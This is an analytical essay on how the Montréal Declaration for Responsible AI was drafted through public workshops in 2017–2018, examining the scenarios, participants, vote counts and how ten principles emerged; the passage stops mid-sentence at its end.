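# The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI and the public workshops behind it

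## Where the Declaration came from and why its organisers wanted early deliberation

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten non-binding ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Université de Montréal unveiled it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, according to *Official launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists the Declaration's three aims as developing an ethical framework for AI, guiding the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and opening a national and international forum for discussion.

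The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the design scholar Christophe Abrassart led the university team behind the Declaration. Before writing the final text, the organisers presented a short draft to more than 500 citizens, experts and interested parties such as companies, unions and associations, mostly in workshops. They called this process co-construction. They wanted early deliberation, meaning organised public discussion of a technology's purposes and limits before anyone has settled its rules and uses.

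### A forum in Montréal

Work on the Declaration began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, at Montréal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017. *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017) reports that about 400 people from AI research, universities and government attended. At the close of the forum, the organisers presented a preliminary version of the Declaration and invited the public to comment. Workshops started in February 2018, and Université de Montréal published the interim results that June in *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018). Three more activities followed in the autumn, and the final text came out in December.

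Montréal was an obvious place for the Declaration. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data), taught at the Université de Montréal, and laboratories and start-ups had grown up around deep learning research in the city. The organisers argued that such research brings ethical and social responsibilities.

The organisers also had a commercial motive. Palais des congrès de Montréal's *Montréal continuing to emerge as major AI player with two conventions* (2017), a press release issued three days before the forum, describes the university, the research funder and the convention centre as "determined to position Québec as an AI hub". The two motives are compatible, but the commercial one matters for an objection that members of the public later raised. In a thesis based on twelve interviews, Senneville Robert found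 that representatives of Montréal's AI sector identified more strongly with "ethical and responsible" development than their Toronto counterparts. Senneville Robert attributed the difference to structural conditions in the two cities.

The Declaration had precedents. In 2017 a three-day conference at Asilomar had produced 23 principles, which more than 1,200 researchers signed, and France's data protection authority had run its own participatory exercise. The Montréal organisers said their exercise differed in its scale and its use of scenarios about the near future.

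### The preliminary version

Nine people wrote the draft. Bengio and McGill University's Joëlle Pineau were computer scientists. Dilhac, Christine Tappolet and the University of Michigan's Peter Railton were philosophers, and Martin Gibert was an ethics researcher. Vincent Gautrais came from law, Pascale Lehoux from public health, and Guillaume Chicoisne from IVADO, a Montréal data-science institute.

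They produced a short preamble and seven sentences, one for each of seven values. The organisers distinguish a value from a principle, which states what people should do about the value. For example, the principle for well-being is to increase it, and the principle for autonomy is to respect it.

| Value | Principle in the preliminary version |
|---|---|
| Well-being | AI development should ultimately aim at the well-being of all sentient beings. |
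| Autonomy | It should foster the autonomy of all human beings and responsibly control that of computer systems. |
| Justice | It should promote justice and seek to eliminate discrimination, notably by gender, age, ability, sexual orientation, origin and religious belief. |
| Privacy | It should guarantee respect for privacy and give users access to their personal data and to the types of information an algorithm uses. |
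| Knowledge | It should promote critical thinking and protect people against propaganda and manipulation. |
| Democracy | It should encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate. |
| Responsibility | Those who develop AI should take responsibility by working against the risks of their innovations. |

In their full account of the process, Université de Montréal's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), the organisers describe the wording of the seven principles as deliberately very simple and consensual, so that public deliberation could interpret and complete them. It is hard to imagine anyone at a public meeting opposing one. The organisers left the harder question of what to do when two principles conflict to the discussions.

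### The case for asking the public, and asking early

The organisers' simplest argument was about timing. If society and industry ignored the changes AI was bringing, or argued about whether machines are really intelligent, they would only defer the problem until nobody could steer the technology any longer. Dilhac later made the point more specifically to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. He said the time to act is before the digital infrastructure is completely in place, because afterwards there is little or no room to manoeuvre. Deliberating early means discussing things that do not exist yet, a difficulty the organisers partly acknowledge when they write that AI's social effects are still poorly known. This is why the workshops used short stories set in 2025.

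The organisers need a separate argument, beyond timing, for why citizens should do the deliberating. They argue that calculation can show people how to reach a goal but not which goal to choose. Their example is a nuclear strike meant to weaken an enemy. Counting the consequences cannot determine whether to launch it until somebody has decided which goods to count. All technical progress carries risk, and the preamble to the final Declaration leaves it to citizens to choose the moral and political ends that give those risks meaning.

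The organisers also wanted public deliberation because values can conflict. Suppose a medical application could cure serious illnesses more effectively by using personal data that patients never agreed to share. Using the data would promote well-being but disregard consent. Experts can explain how the software works and what it would do for patients, but the organisers held that expertise can't settle how much consent is worth. They thought that choice belonged to all members of a democratic society, not to a minority, however expert. They gave the ethicists in the process a supporting role of securing good conditions for discussion, clarifying the issues, and pointing out arguments known to be mistaken or biased. In a dispute about values, pointing out such arguments can come close to taking a side.

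The argument that the choice belongs to everyone also does not obviously justify leaving it to the 500 people who came to workshops in a society of several million. The organisers therefore based the workshops' authority on the quality of the reasoning. They insisted that co-construction was not an opinion poll, because participants were asked for reasoned answers and recommendations, not just whether they feared robot surgeons. Proposals made in this way, they argued, have a democratic legitimacy that puts pressure on public authorities and industry to respond. They were inconsistent about how much legitimacy, claiming "strong" democratic legitimacy in the summary of Université de Montréal's final report but, in the chapter on method, "a certain" legitimacy, which is easier to defend.

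To parliamentarians Dilhac added a reason from trust: the deployment of AI needs public trust, and only a participatory process can sustain it.

The organisers wanted people to discuss the general directions and goals of AI research in universities, companies and government bodies, as well as AI products. They pointed to nuclear physics, which did not begin as a search for bombs but later included several research programmes with that aim. Their example is Melody, a chatbot that offers medical diagnoses by telephone. It raises questions such as whether Melody should list every possible diagnosis to a frightened user, and who is to blame when the diagnosis is wrong. People can also ask whether anyone should build Melody at all, even if it were more accurate than a doctor, when the same money could train more doctors, but public discussion of that question is only useful before the money is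 spent.

### Ignorance, populism and four conditions

The organisers answer two traditional objections to consulting the public. The first is that ordinary people are too ignorant to understand issues that call for scientific, legal and political knowledge. The second is that participation invites demagogues to flatter popular prejudice, with results that may be unreasonable or even tyrannical towards minorities. The organisers concede that nobody, not even an expert, can be fully rid of prejudice and irrationality, but they claim that groups can overcome these faults if four necessary conditions are met.

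- *Diversity.* Each group should mix people of different social backgrounds, genders, generations and ethnic origins. This is partly a matter of inclusion, but the organisers also expect better debate when people bring different perspectives.
- *Information.* Participants with no relevant knowledge may amplify one another's errors, so accessible and reliable information has to come before the discussion.
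- *Moderation.* People tend to accept only what confirms their existing beliefs, and groups tend to drift towards the extreme: a group that starts out wary of AI may end up hostile to it. A moderator can help, and so can an unexpected turn in the story under discussion.
- *Repetition.* Nobody can meet the other conditions in a meeting of millions. The organisers therefore proposed many small groups, which they called iteration.

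These precautions are sensible and partly answer the charge of ignorance, though they do less about populism. Good moderation may keep a demagogue from taking over a workshop, but it cannot control what happens to the proposals once they enter ordinary politics.

### What Condorcet's theorem can and cannot do here

To back up the case for many groups, the organisers turn to the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician active in the French Revolution. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly and that the voters judge independently. In a group of odd size *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

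P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The theorem is just as strong in the other direction. If *p* is 0.4, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. Adding people helps only if they are already more likely than not to be right.

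The organisers acknowledge that in very large groups, nobody can be sure that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. They have people discuss the questions in the hope that well-run discussion will bring members up to that standard. They admit that discussion breaks the theorem's other condition, that members judge independently, and they propose to compensate by increasing the number of groups.

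If 11 people are each right with probability 0.6, but ten of them adopt the first speaker's view, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than one person alone. Repeating the exercise with 15 separate groups and counting each group as one vote can recover some of the lost accuracy, because the majority of groups is then right about 79% of the time. But that figure assumes the groups are independent, and these groups all worked from the same draft, with scenarios and introductory talks from the same team. A slant in that material would push every group the same way. The organisers also write that discussion "guarantees" the competence condition, which is too strong, given their own warning that groups drift to extremes.

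A deeper difficulty is that the theorem assumes a correct answer. The question of whether a smart refrigerator will pass data to an insurer has one, but the question of how much privacy a society should give up for better health may not. If such questions did have correct answers, some people would presumably find them more often than others, and it would be natural to call those people experts. That would undercut the organisers' argument that conflicts of value have no expert solution. The organisers could reply that citizens are judging something else, such as which policy best fits values the society already shares, but they do not work this out. Their argument from value conflict supports public deliberation better than the mathematics does.

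### Does writing principles endorse the technology?

Members of the public asked the organisers blunt questions, which the organisers printed in their introduction. They asked who was writing the Declaration and whether it was a slightly vain exercise for academics. The most searching question was whether drawing up principles for developing AI amounts to endorsing it, and whether the effort would be better spent on criticism.

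The organisers reply that such worries rest on real historical precedents and deserve an answer. But they say that deploring the effects of technology will neither stop innovation nor change its course, whereas taking part in democratic deliberation lets people keep some control. This argument for taking part has some force, but it does not quite answer the critics, who asked whether the exercise lends approval to AI. It could do so even if criticism by itself achieves little. The reply also fits poorly with the Melody example, in which not building the system was supposed to be a real option.

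Other evidence supports the worry. Dilhac defended public involvement partly as a condition for deploying AI. Pineau, one of the nine drafters, was about to head Facebook's new research laboratory in Montréal, according to the Palais des congrès de Montréal release. But Dilhac also told parliamentarians that industry must stop wanting to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, and none of this evidence shows that companies dictated the draft.

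### How early was it?

AI research and investment were well under way by the time the organisers consulted the public. The organisers date the rise of decision algorithms in medicine to the 1950s. At the end of 2018, Bengio wrote in The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration* that large companies had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI firms for five or six years. Facebook and DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, had both chosen heads for Montréal laboratories before the forum opened. *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020) describes hundreds of millions in government funding for AI research infrastructure, and a small number of actors who positioned themselves to control the direction of most taxpayer-funded initiatives.

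The workshops seem early relative to regulation and everyday use of AI. Bengio said existing laws were often ill-suited to AI and hoped the Declaration would form a basis for new ones. Many of the uses discussed, such as robots caring for people with dementia, were still largely in the future.

The workshop participants started from a draft list of seven values that nine academics and researchers had picked. In their account of the method, the organisers write that the question of which principles belong in such a declaration came first, and that the workshops then took up how controversies might arise and what to do about them. Participants could still propose additions, and the list grew from seven principles to ten.

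## How the workshops ran and who took part

Participants at a citizen café in March or April 2018 got coffee, half an hour of talks about AI and its ethics, and a booklet. The booklet contained the principles from the preliminary version of the Declaration, a glossary, and a list of the kinds of measures a group might propose, with examples. Participants then joined a table of six to ten people, where a facilitator led a discussion of a scenario about AI in Québec in 2025.

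Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), in *Démarche et méthodologie*, describe three stages of work at the table:

1. *Issues for 2025.* Participants wrote down on sticky notes, each on their own, the ethical issues they saw in the scenario. The table discussed and grouped the notes, then voted with coloured stickers and put three priority issues on a poster.
2. *Measures for 2018–2020.* The table proposed things Québec could do soon to prepare for those issues, such as a law, a label or a training programme.
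3. *A front page from 2020.* The table wrote a headline and opening paragraph for an imaginary newspaper announcing the launch of one measure. The organisers wanted people to think about the time and organisation that collective action takes.

Participants wrote down their ideas alone before talking, which was a sensible precaution because everyone's ideas reached the board before a confident speaker could set the direction. However, they sorted their notes under the seven principles of the draft they were supposed to test. If an issue fitted none of the principles, the table could propose a new one.

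### Cafés and full days

The organisers ran this sequence in two main formats. Déclaration de Montréal, the project's website, carries a typical timetable for each.

| | Citizen café | Co-construction day |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Public libraries | An arts centre in Montréal and a museum in Québec City |
| Participants | Anyone who came | Citizens, experts and interested parties |
| Length | About three hours | 8.30 am to 4.30 pm |
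| Introduction to AI | 30 minutes | One hour |
| Issues for 2025 | About one hour | 90 minutes, then an hour with all tables together |
| Proposals | About one hour, including the front page | 75 minutes, then an hour of presentations |

The café was a modified "world café", a method in which people change tables at intervals while a host stays behind to brief the newcomers. The organisers kept participants at the same table so that each group could go deeper into its scenario. Participants did not hear what the other tables had discussed until the closing half-hour.

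The full day gave tables more time to question one another, and the organisers meant it to bring different professions together. They hoped that experts who took part as ordinary citizens would have less authority over everyone else, but it is not clear how often that happened. The organisers describe two tables in detail, one from each format. The café table had eight citizens. The full-day table had nearly ten researchers and experts on subjects such as changes in work and corporate responsibility, plus one citizen who had already attended a library workshop.

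### Working backwards from 2025

The workshops used a method from foresight, the study of possible futures to guide present decisions. Participants first imagined 2025, then worked back to what Québec should do by 2020. The organisers picked 2025 because it was close but fell in the middle of the decade when they expected AI to spread through society.

The organisers had two main reasons for starting with a story set in 2025. A story helps people talk about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the organisers thought an unfamiliar situation would loosen fixed ideas. A group that starts from a future problem has to ask what would have prevented it, when it might otherwise only adjust today's institutions.

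A team of nine wrote the eighteen scenarios. Four were about health, five the smart city, three education, two justice and five work, with one about a family's carbon score counted under both the smart city and work. The organisers print five in full, and each of these combines a problem in the sector, a user's experience, a type of machine learning and some ethical issues. In the health scenario on "digital twins", a man learns that one of the 126 people whose health profiles match his has depression, and an algorithm advises him to get preventive treatment and work less. In a justice scenario, an algorithm puts a woman's risk of reoffending at 80%. The judge prefers a new rehabilitation programme, but the algorithm has no data on the programme and cannot assess it.

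These stories are good for starting an argument, but they also contain hints about possible solutions. The table of work experts discussed a logistics company that might cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs. In the story, a union representative wants a cooperative to process data, and the managers regret that they did not know which public service to ask for advice. The table's front page announced a new government committee on the digital transition, with a programme to support cooperatives among its first measures. It also announced a 2 billion dollar insurance fund, paid for from AI's productivity gains, which was not in the story. So the participants added ideas of their own, though the scenario probably influenced their proposals.

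Starting from 2025 has another drawback. In most of the scenarios the technology is already in use, so the natural question is how to manage it. Participants who wanted to ask whether anyone should build it had to set the scenario aside. Some did, including one who remarked, in English, "Just because you can doesn't mean you should."

### Eight citizens and the self-driving car

The organisers describe a café table at which eight people met for three hours in a Montréal public library. The participants were interested in new technology and also walked or cycled with their families.

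Their scenario was set in a part of Montréal where self-driving cars travel at 25 km/h on most streets and 50 km/h on a few main roads, behind safety barriers. The cars run in an "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people even at the passenger's expense. Cyclists protest against the barriers by throwing themselves in front of the cars, knowing that the altruistic mode protects them. In the full version of the story, a man has secretly switched his wife's car to an "egoistic" mode out of love, and the car severely injures a protester.

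In their first notes, the participants asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars and whether travel would lose its spontaneity. They wondered if poor neighbourhoods would get the same road layouts as rich ones, and if only the better-off would enjoy smooth traffic. They also asked whether anyone could trace people's journeys, who would be responsible for an accident, and whether somebody could hack a whole fleet. None of the seven principles was about hacking, so the participants proposed adding security.

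After nearly 45 minutes of discussion they voted, and three issues came out on top:

- *Security.* A central system keeps traffic flowing for everyone, but it is also easy to hack.
- *Justice.* The system might have different settings for different social classes, such as VIP settings for some people and worse routes for poor neighbourhoods.
- *Well-being and autonomy.* People might lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would know where they were.

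The group then made six proposals, and the organisers print three of them. One was training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence. Another was a committee of several parties, with the power to make decisions, to deal with incidents and injustices. The third was a review of the city's urban plan during the transition.

The group dated its front page 13 March 2020 and gave it the headline "First workshop in autonomous mobility literacy". In the article, Québec's public libraries have launched a course on using self-driving vehicles. It covers vigilance, the rules, algorithm settings, and how pedestrians, bicycles, trucks and self-driving cars can share the street. It also includes test rides and advice on getting involved in the city's decision-making committee.

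The organisers praise the group's "institutional creativity". The committee is the boldest of the three printed proposals, but on the front page it is only one topic in a course, and the review of the urban plan is missing. A course also does little about a traffic system that favours the rich. The group may have chosen libraries partly because it was meeting in one. The organisers had chosen libraries as venues partly because they expected them to play a key role in introducing AI responsibly.

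Dilhac and Abrassart contrast this discussion with the Moral Machine, an online experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The experiment adapts the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. Dilhac and Abrassart warn of a "paradigm bias", in which people who see self-driving cars only through crash dilemmas may miss everything else about them. The eight citizens discussed how to set the algorithms, and one note included a question about responsibility for accidents. But in their final list, they presented the settings as a matter of social class and did not mention crashes.

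The contrast is fair but limited, because the organisers wrote the scenario to open a discussion about sharing the street and gave it to people who walk and cycle. A different scenario, or a group of taxi drivers, could well have produced a different top three.

### A freer discussion at the Maison d'Haïti

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran several citizen cafés outside the libraries. Their sessions lasted two hours, used very short scenarios and left more room for open conversation. On 25 April 2018 they held one at the Maison d'Haïti in Montréal, where secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed a smart refrigerator.

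In the longer version of that scenario, the refrigerator nudges a family to eat more healthily, and the question is how the family and its insurer should share the gains. At a winter school in February, one table discussing the refrigerator proposed nationalising AI and making computer scientists civil servants. At the Maison d'Haïti, participants talked about cooking as something people do for one another and raised questions of authenticity, social skill and the "touch of love" in a meal. The organisers report that nobody had raised these issues in the other consultations using this scenario.

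The format may have helped, since nobody had to produce a front page by the end of the afternoon. But the participants were also different, and one session is not enough to separate the two explanations. If the participants made the difference, then who attended the other workshops matters a great deal.

### How many workshops, and how many people?

The organisers published inconsistent counts of the workshops. In June 2018, Université de Montréal reported about fifteen workshops in three months and, elsewhere in the same document, more than ten between February and May. In the December account, Dilhac and Abrassart repeat the figure of fifteen in three months in their summary, but give fifteen from February to October in their introduction and more than ten over that longer period in their chapter on method.

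Most of the disagreement disappears with the help of the dated list in Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. Between 16 February and 27 April 2018 it has fourteen workshops and discussions:

- eight library cafés
- two co-construction days
- one workshop at a winter school
- two workshops in an undergraduate course
- the session at the Maison d'Haïti

That makes about fifteen in three calendar months. Without the course workshops and the freer session there are eleven, which fits "more than ten". The counts that run to October include a co-construction day in Paris on 9 October, which had 26 participants according to Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018). The list is probably incomplete, because it includes only one of the students' sessions outside the libraries.

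The total of more than 500 participants is harder to check. The organisers gave it in June and repeated it unchanged in December, after the Paris day and a meeting of about 50 union officials and employees. The winter workshops had 45 tables of six to ten people, or 270 to 450 places, so the total presumably includes people from the looser events too. Some people came more than once, as the citizen at the work table did, so 500 attendances could mean somewhat fewer individuals.

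Fewer than half of the participants gave personal details. The chart by sex covers 227 people, split 122 to 105, and the answers in the education chart add up to 218. The June and December reports contain the same charts, so the charts describe only the winter workshops.

### Who came

The organisers recruited participants through institutions rather than from the population at large. University faculties, research centres and their networks brought in people who develop or use AI. To reach the general public, the organisers relied on their partners' websites and social media, but found that each library's local recruitment mattered most. All eight library cafés took place in or around Montréal and Québec City.

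The organisers report that nearly equal numbers of men and women took part, and that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. The chart of occupations has fifteen categories, including public administration, teaching, research, health care and information technology. Because 34% of respondents named more than one, many people appear in it more than once.

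About 220 participants from Québec and Paris allowed the organisers to print their names. They include Dilhac, Gibert, Lehoux and Chicoisne, four of the nine people who drafted the preliminary version. Some of the people who tested the draft had therefore also written it, though four people could not have dominated 45 tables.

This group is narrower than the organisers' own condition of diversity within each table requires. The charts do not cover ethnic origin, and they give only combined totals for all the workshops, so they don't show how mixed any one table was. They show a mix of genders, but not the mix of generations or schooling that the organisers called for. The final text of the Declaration (Déclaration de Montréal, 2023) nonetheless credits the principles to a diversity of participants in public places, meeting rooms, researchers' offices, classrooms and online, "always with the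 same rigour".

### What random selection would have changed

When recruitment is open to anyone, people who are interested in AI, follow a library's announcements and have a free afternoon are more likely to come, and they may see AI differently from people who stay at home. The alternative is to invite people drawn at random from the population, then choose among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, schooling and region.

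Random selection would probably have brought in more older people and more people without post-secondary education. It would also have made the group easier to defend as a cross-section of Québec. But it costs more, especially if organisers pay people for their time, and it does not entirely remove self-selection, because people can refuse the invitation. A group that matches the population in age and schooling may still differ from it in attitudes to technology.

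Random selection would not have made every table diverse either. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random group of 500 would include about 25 of its members. But a random table of eight would have only about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of including at least one, so roughly two tables in three would discuss their scenario without anyone from that minority. To meet their own condition, the organisers would also have had to assign people to tables deliberately.

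The organisers' best defence is that co-construction, with its many small meetings, was not an opinion poll. Exact proportions matter less if the aim is to collect issues and reasons, because one person is enough to raise a point such as cooking being an act of affection.

That defence works only if somebody in the room is likely to raise the point, and holding more meetings does not help much if the same kind of people come to each. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' claim that the workshops' legitimacy comes partly from including everyone in the deliberation, for which they cite the political scientists Loïc Blondiaux and Yves Sintomer. Anyone could walk into a library café, but most of those who did were young and well educated. The organisers were not running a poll, but they did ask tables to vote and later counted how many tables had given priority to each principle,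 and those counts depend on who was sitting at the tables.

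## How the discussions became ten principles

The records from the 45 winter discussion tables were sticky notes, posters, imaginary front pages and the team's transcripts. Nathalie Voarino, the Declaration's scientific coordinator, and three other researchers wrote up the findings for the final report from Université de Montréal. They used the program NVivo for thematic analysis, which means labelling passages by theme and then grouping the labels.

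The team sorted the discussions into twelve categories of concern: governance, social justice, freedoms, social and digital change, privacy, consent, the environment, influence, shared responsibility, stress, security and transparency. The categories overlap, so a remark about an insurer reading health data could count as both privacy and consent. The team acknowledges that this is only one way of sorting the discussions. It sorted the participants' proposed measures into eleven categories that do not overlap, so it could count them.

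### What the tables ranked as priorities

For each value in the preliminary version, the organisers counted how many tables had linked it to at least one of their two or three priority issues.

| Starting value | Education (9 tables) | Justice system (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | Published total (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
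| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

There is a mistake in the justice row. Its sector figures add up to 23, not 21, which would put justice level with well-being.

The totals also depend on how many tables discussed each sector. Health had twelve tables and work only five, and all five work tables gave priority to justice. If each sector counted equally, justice would rise to second place, with an average of 57% of tables, behind responsibility at 64%. Five tables are too few to make this a better ranking, but the choice of scenarios clearly affected the order.

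The counts also do not measure how strongly people felt. The published totals add up to 161, but 45 tables choosing at most three issues each could have chosen no more than 135, so some issues must have counted towards more than one value. The organisers warn that an issue outside a table's top three is not necessarily less important. They also say they wrote the scenarios around risks and ethical issues they had already identified, and suggest that readers discount some of the participants' scepticism about AI for that reason. The ranking should be discounted for the same reason, since it came from discussions of those scenarios.

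The counts show that all seven values mattered to people in every sector, but they did not determine the final list. The drafters kept democracy, which came last, and removed knowledge as a separate principle.

### Laws, training and independent bodies

Participants put 190 priority proposals on their tables' posters. Adding up the sector figures gives 49 legal measures, 36 kinds of training and 32 new or existing bodies to oversee AI, together 62% of the total. Another 20 were ways of evaluating AI, such as certification, and 15 were codes of ethics. Participants made other suggestions in discussion, which the team used in its write-up but did not count.

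Some proposals were quite specific:

- *Legal rules.* One table wanted a human judge to hear every appeal against a computer's decision. Participants discussing self-driving vehicles suggested a moratorium of one or two years on AI in public transport.
- *Training.* A table on predictive policing proposed a compulsory course in three years of secondary school, covering what AI is, what it does and the ethical responsibilities it brings.
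- *Independent bodies.* Suggestions ranged from an ombudsman for disputes between patients and doctors to a telephone line for complaints about discrimination by connected objects.

These three kinds of measure came up in every sector, but the counts don't support the organisers' claim that all the tables agreed on them. The posters from the nine education tables, for instance, included only one proposal for an oversight body.

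The organisers also conclude that participants favoured a largely state-led system, because few tables proposed financial incentives, insurance schemes or contracts. That is a fair reading of the posters, but the exercise encouraged state-led proposals. People asked what Québec should do by 2020 will naturally think of laws and public bodies.

### Contributions from outside the winter workshops

Déclaration de Montréal describes the three autumn activities as contributing to the policy recommendations. The Paris day had discussion tables on democracy, the environment and work. At the democracy table, seven researchers, experts and students discussed a faked video of a president and proposed a red, yellow and green label for the reliability of news. The organisers also met members of a coalition for cultural diversity and had graduate students practise writing policy briefs. One student group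 called for an independent Québec body to regulate the use of shared data.

The online questionnaire had 35 questions, five for each of the seven starting values, and 83 people answered, 17 of them in English. Several respondents knew a lot about AI. Martin Gibert, who co-wrote the preliminary version, summarised the answers with selected quotations and phrases such as "a very strong majority", but gave no percentages. People could also send written briefs on any part of the draft, which Gibert grouped under the same values.

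Some answers correspond closely to the final text. A very strong majority opposed letting an autonomous weapon kill a human being, and the Declaration reserves the decision to kill for humans. But the organisers had chosen the questions. When they asked whether society should fight technology's capture of people's attention, many respondents were sceptical or wanted more information. The Declaration nonetheless tells developers to avoid creating dependency through attention-capturing techniques. Respondents who worried about "technological hypnosis" may have persuaded the drafters, or the drafters may already have held that view when they wrote the question.

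### From seven values to ten principles

The seven sentences of the preliminary version became ten principles with 62 numbered clauses. In their summary of the winter results, the organisers list five possible new principles: diversity, equity, prudence, explainability and environmental sustainability. Diversity and equity would both be drawn from the principle of justice.

| Preliminary version | Final version |
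|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy, which now includes digital literacy and critical thinking |
| Justice | Equity; diversity inclusion |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Knowledge | No principle of its own; its content is mainly under autonomy |
| Democracy | Democratic participation, which now includes explainability |
| Responsibility | Responsibility |
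| None | Prudence; sustainable development; solidarity |

The drafters removed knowledge, put explainability under democratic participation, and added solidarity. Without these changes, splitting justice and adding the other three proposals would have produced eleven principles instead of ten.

Moving explainability changed its content. Participants had wanted people to be able to understand an algorithm's decision and act on it. Under the final text, AI systems that make decisions affecting someone's life, quality of life or reputation must be intelligible to their creators. The decisions should also be justifiable in language that the people affected understand, and the justification should take the form people would expect from a human making the same kind of decision. This partly answers a participant's question about why anyone should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from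 a judge. The principle does not include a right to appeal.

The organisers report that trust in AI and its reliability came up regularly, so the principle of prudence had broad support. Sustainability had much less support in the published findings. The environment has the shortest entry of the twelve categories, with one sentence of description and one quotation from a participant who complained that people forget to talk about it. It still became a full principle with four clauses. The environmental harm from computing is a good reason to include it, but the drafters seem to have relied on their own judgement of its importance as well as on what they heard.

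Solidarity is harder to trace because it was not among the five proposed additions, but much of its content comes from the workshops. Participants in every sector wanted to keep good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, and they worried that machines would leave people more isolated. The organisers had filed the wish for good relationships under well-being. Under the solidarity principle in the final text, AI should not replace people in duties that require quality human relationships, and health care systems should take account of patients' relationships with family and staff.

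Other parts of the principle have less support in the winter findings. One clause warns against encouraging cruelty towards robots that resemble people or animals, a concern the team does not list. Another covers sharing risks across society. Participants proposed insurance funds against job losses, but insurance and contracts made up only three of the 190 counted proposals.

Gibert's summary of the questionnaire lists the relevant new principles in brackets after each starting value. Solidarity appears after justice, along with equity and diversity. So the drafters probably made solidarity a separate principle while revising the text, by combining concerns about relationships, isolation and shared risk. The same headings include a new principle called "publicité", apparently meaning openness to public scrutiny. No final principle has that name, so there was probably an intermediate list.

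### What happened to four demands

Most participants wanted AI to remain a tool and a human to make the final decision, whether in court, in hiring or in medical diagnosis. The Declaration kept this demand, but its French and English versions differ. In French, the final decision "should" fall to a human being, with no exception. In the English text of the Montréal Declaration (2018), it "must", but only "where time and circumstance permit". Some questionnaire respondents had mentioned urgent decisions, which may explain the exception but not why it appears only in English. A hospital using AI in an emergency could rely on that exception, which is a loss for participants who wanted a human decision every time.

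The winter findings attribute the call to nationalise AI to "some tables", but cite only the winter-school table. None of the principles calls for public ownership. The drafters support shared algorithms and open data, and they want a varied supply of AI systems to prevent monopolies. That reflects a concern shared by a large majority of participants, but it assumes several competing suppliers, which is nearly the opposite of nationalisation. Leaving the proposal out was reasonable, since only one of the 45 tables supported it.

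The right to have personal data erased had much wider support. Participants at the tables on education, justice and work called for some form of it, and questionnaire respondents were overwhelmingly in favour. The final text promises people "extensive control" over their data, especially its collection, use and dissemination, but does not mention erasure. A generous reading of "control" could include erasure, but participants had asked for something more definite.

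Participants in a justice workshop were ready to add a principle of "agentivité", meaning each person's capacity to change course. They feared that an algorithm trained on someone's past would treat that person as unable to change. The drafters did not add the principle, but they kept the idea in a clause under the diversity principle against locking people into a profile or fixing their identity, especially in education, justice and business.

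### Who made the final choices

The Montréal Declaration credits eighteen people as the team behind its text. Nine of them had written the preliminary version. The other nine included Abrassart and Voarino, along with specialists in computer science, law, ethics, economics and library science. All eighteen worked or studied at universities or research institutes, though Pineau was also at Facebook. None was listed as a representative of the citizens who took part in the workshops.

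Voarino sat on the committee and knew the winter material well. But this also meant that some of the same people ran the workshops, analysed the results and wrote the text, so an outsider had little chance to notice if a theme was being left out.

The organisers are fairly open about having used their judgement. They write that they based the choice of principles on their understanding of what participants expected from society, and on a wish to cover priority issues, balance the values and keep the text coherent. They add that no ready-made formula exists for selecting principles, so they chose them through a complex process of adjustment that they call deliberation. They also used that word for the public workshops, but here the drafters were deliberating.

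Turning the participants' proposals into principles required some discretion, because the proposals sometimes contradicted one another and a text that included all of them would have been useless as a guide. Keeping only the values with the most votes would have been worse, since the scenarios influenced the votes.

The drafters had similar freedom over policy recommendations, which they organised around four priority areas: the governance of algorithms, digital literacy, the inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability. Of the tables' three favourite measures, laws and oversight bodies clearly fit under governance, and training under literacy. The organisers write in the summary of their method that the four areas "imposed themselves", but in the winter findings they write that these areas "seemed to us" to have priority. The second description is more accurate, particularly for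 ecology.

The winter team writes that it kept its analysis descriptive and as close as possible to the citizens' own words, and the introduction to the Declaration calls the principles a work of co-construction. Readers can partly check the claim about the winter findings, because the team gives the place, date and scenario for statements that a whole table agreed on, but the principles have no such references. Université de Montréal's web page for the Declaration lists the six parts of the final report and a later activity report, but no posters, transcripts or successive drafts.

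To check the claim of co-construction, an outsider would need several more documents:

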